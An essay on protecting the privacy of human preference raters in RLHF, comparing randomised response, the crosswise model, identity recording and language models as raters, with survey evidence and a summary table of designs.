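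*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) and *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) both study the local version, in which the learner receives only altered labels. Neither version hides the text raters write. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that label privacy treats prompts and responses as public, which is a poor assumption for Outlier contributors who write their own prompts.

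### Will raters follow the coin?

The method works only if people who toss two heads send the required label even when they disagree with it. Some may refuse, especially if it's the label their reviewer dislikes. Suppose a tenth of raters ignore the coins and always send "decline". The observed share for the direct answer falls from 55 to 49.5 per cent, and the formula then gives an estimate of 49 per cent instead of 60. If the same people had answered "decline" to an ordinary question, the share for the direct answer would have been 54 per cent, which is still a majority.

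The correction that removes the coin's noise also magnifies any tampering with labels after the toss. Zhou and colleagues prove more generally that corrupting labels after randomisation leads to worse guarantees than corrupting them before.

In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) tested how 6,505 Mechanical Turk workers used such methods. Some of these workers probably also do labelling work. Each played one of two dice games for a $2 bonus. In the first, they privately predicted a roll and then said whether they had been right. Nobody could catch an individual cheat, but only one prediction in six should succeed, so the number of claimed wins above that rate showed how many people had lied. In the second, they had to roll a six to win, and the software recorded the roll.

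The researchers then asked some workers directly whether they had reported honestly, and asked the rest using one of three randomised methods. The most successful was the crosswise model, which replaces the coin with a fact the researchers don't know about each person, such as whether their mother was born in January or February. People see the sensitive question and the birth-month question together and say only whether their two answers are the same or different. The estimate uses Warner's formula, with the share of people born in those months in place of $q$.

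| | Private prediction | Recorded roll |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who cheated | About 25% | About 5% |
| Estimate from the direct question | Under 5% | About 5% |
| Estimate from the crosswise model | Just over 15% | About 13% |
| Cheats who admitted it when asked directly | 10% | About 70% |
| Honest workers whom the crosswise model counted as cheats | 10.7% | 11.9% |

In the first game, the crosswise model classified individuals no more accurately overall than the direct question did. It got almost 30 per cent of cheats to admit what they had done, compared with 10 per cent for the direct question, but it also counted about a tenth of the honest workers as cheats. The other two methods barely increased admissions. One gave a slightly negative estimate of cheating in the second game, which can happen when people disobey an instruction to give the guilty answer.

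Careless answers could explain the false confessions. If a share $r$ of honest people pick "same" or "different" at random, the formula counts $r/2$ of the group as guilty. Random answers from between a fifth and a quarter of workers would therefore be enough to produce the figures in the table.

When asked directly, cheats were much more likely to confess if the researchers could have checked the roll, although only about 20 people cheated in that group, and they may have been unusual. Privacy doesn't automatically make people honest. Being checkable may help when there is a fact to check, but there is no record to check a rater's preference against.

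Other evidence on the crosswise model is mixed. In *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, Schnell and Thomas (2023) compared 141 crosswise estimates with answers to direct questions. The crosswise estimates were 4.9 percentage points higher on average, but the difference was smaller in general populations than among groups such as students. Schnell and Thomas doubt that the method improves general surveys much.

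Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2021) are more favourable to the method. In *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior*, they reviewed 45 studies and concluded that it works better than direct questions, especially on sensitive behaviour. However, 39 of these studies assumed that a higher admission rate is more accurate, and only Höglinger and Jann could check individual answers. Sagoe and colleagues also treated questions as more sensitive the further the direct estimate was from 50 per cent. Random answers pull every estimate towards 50 per cent, so they would produce much the same apparent advantage on sensitive questions.

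In *Nothing but the truth?*, Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021) report the best result in the method's favour. They told some of their 1,946 students to make themselves look good when answering about a traffic offence. This badly distorted the direct answers but not the crosswise estimates. Students also felt that the crosswise model kept their answers more confidential. It's harder to fake an answer when neither option looks innocent, which would help when a rater wants to please a reviewer. But an instruction to fake wouldn't affect people who answer at random either.

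These methods may work better for preference labels than for measuring cheating. Raters often split fairly evenly on contested pairs, and random answers hardly change an estimate that is already near 50 per cent. The bigger danger is that raters who don't trust the procedure will find a way to give the approved answer anyway.

### Recording who the raters are

A company may also want to know whose opinions its labels represent. If it treats raters as a sample of the public, it needs some record of their age, politics or religion. But each extra detail makes a rater easier to identify. Two genders, five age bands, five ethnic groups and four religions make 200 combinations, which is one per person on a project with 200 raters.

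In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowdworkers to judge the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement, then explain which parts of their identity had influenced their judgments. Of the five who were interviewed afterwards, one said she had been uncomfortable sharing intimate information until she was reassured that Prolific, the site that recruited her, would not share her data. Another felt comfortable because he could enter the details alone at his computer.

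Some workers wrote very little, such as the single word "Women", or made comments unrelated to fairness. Arzberger and colleagues interpret this as strategic withdrawal, in which people decided not to put in more effort or emotion. The reasons they give include discomfort with such personal questions, the time pressure of crowdwork, and doubts about whether identity should matter. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the withdrawal came from worries about privacy. The researchers also warn that combining details could identify someone even without a name.

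Asking about people's backgrounds can also change their labels. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had some of their 104 annotators discuss their lived experience with a chatbot before judging ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender. These annotators rated the posts 3.12 out of 5 for harm on average, compared with 2.78 for the others, and called 17.3 per cent of posts clearly harmful, compared with 9.5 per cent. They may have noticed things they would otherwise have missed, or guessed that the researchers wanted them to find harm. Agreement between annotators fell, which is some evidence that they weren't all making the same guess.

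A company can avoid part of this problem by asking about raters' backgrounds after the labelling, as Munir and colleagues did with their control group. It could also leave these details with the outside organisation and receive only totals for large groups. Adding randomised response would be expensive, because the company would need about 4,000 labels instead of 1,000 to estimate the share in each of ten groups with a standard error of five points.

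### Models as raters

A company may not avoid the problem by having language models do the labelling. Models have no jobs to lose, but they can still give labels that look as if they came from someone anxious to seem respectable. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small open models on tweets that people had already labelled, and the models erred in different directions. Zephyr missed 72.9 per cent of the offensive tweets in one set, while Mistral labelled 60.4 per cent of the harmless tweets in another set as hate speech.

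On abortion, all three models made opinion look more neutral than it was. People had labelled 67.5 per cent of the tweets as opposed to abortion, but Zephyr labelled only 27.9 per cent that way, and the other two 43.9 per cent. Changing the instructions did not reliably help. Telling Mistral to be safe and fair lowered its figure to 37.1 per cent, while letting it reason first raised the figure to 53.9 per cent.

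A correct total can also hide these errors. Zephyr estimated that 43.0 per cent of tweets in one set were hateful, the same share as in the human labels. It had missed 31.6 per cent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9 per cent of the others, but these mistakes happened to cancel out in the total.

Kotte calls these patterns social desirability bias, but the audit can't show that the models' training caused them, because the three models differ in many ways. The three are also far weaker than today's leading models, which may do better. A more serious problem is that a company has to compare a model's labels with people's to find such errors, and if those people were afraid to disagree with their employer, a model that copies their cautious labels will pass. Even a company that automates most of its labelling therefore needs some labels that human raters gave in private.

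### The designs compared

The figures below assume opinions are close to evenly divided. The last column shows whether anyone has tested the design's effect on the preferences that raters of AI systems report.

| Design | What it hides | From whom | Cost in data | Tested on AI raters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of confidentiality | Names and labels, if the company keeps its word | Outsiders | None | No |
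| Names removed | The rater's name | Anyone who gets only the edited file | None, but fraud is harder to trace | No |
| Outside organisation holds the names | The link between name and label | The company and the vendor | None, but investigations are slower | No |
| Randomised response, $q$ = 0.75 | The true label, partly | Everyone, including the company | 4 times as many labels, and far more to protect a rater's whole record | No; researchers have reversed existing labels by computer |
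| Crosswise model with a two-month birthday question | The true answer, partly | Everyone, if nobody knows the birthday | About 2.3 times as many answers | No; tested on Mechanical Turk workers who cheated at dice |
| List experiment | Which statements are true of a person | Everyone, except when all or none are true | About 14 times as many people | No |
| Noise added by the company | Single labels, partly | People who study the trained model, but not the company | Some loss of accuracy | No; tested only on labels people had already given |
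| Models as raters | Nothing, since no person gives the label | Does not apply | Private human labels to check the model | Does not apply; Kotte tested models on tweets |
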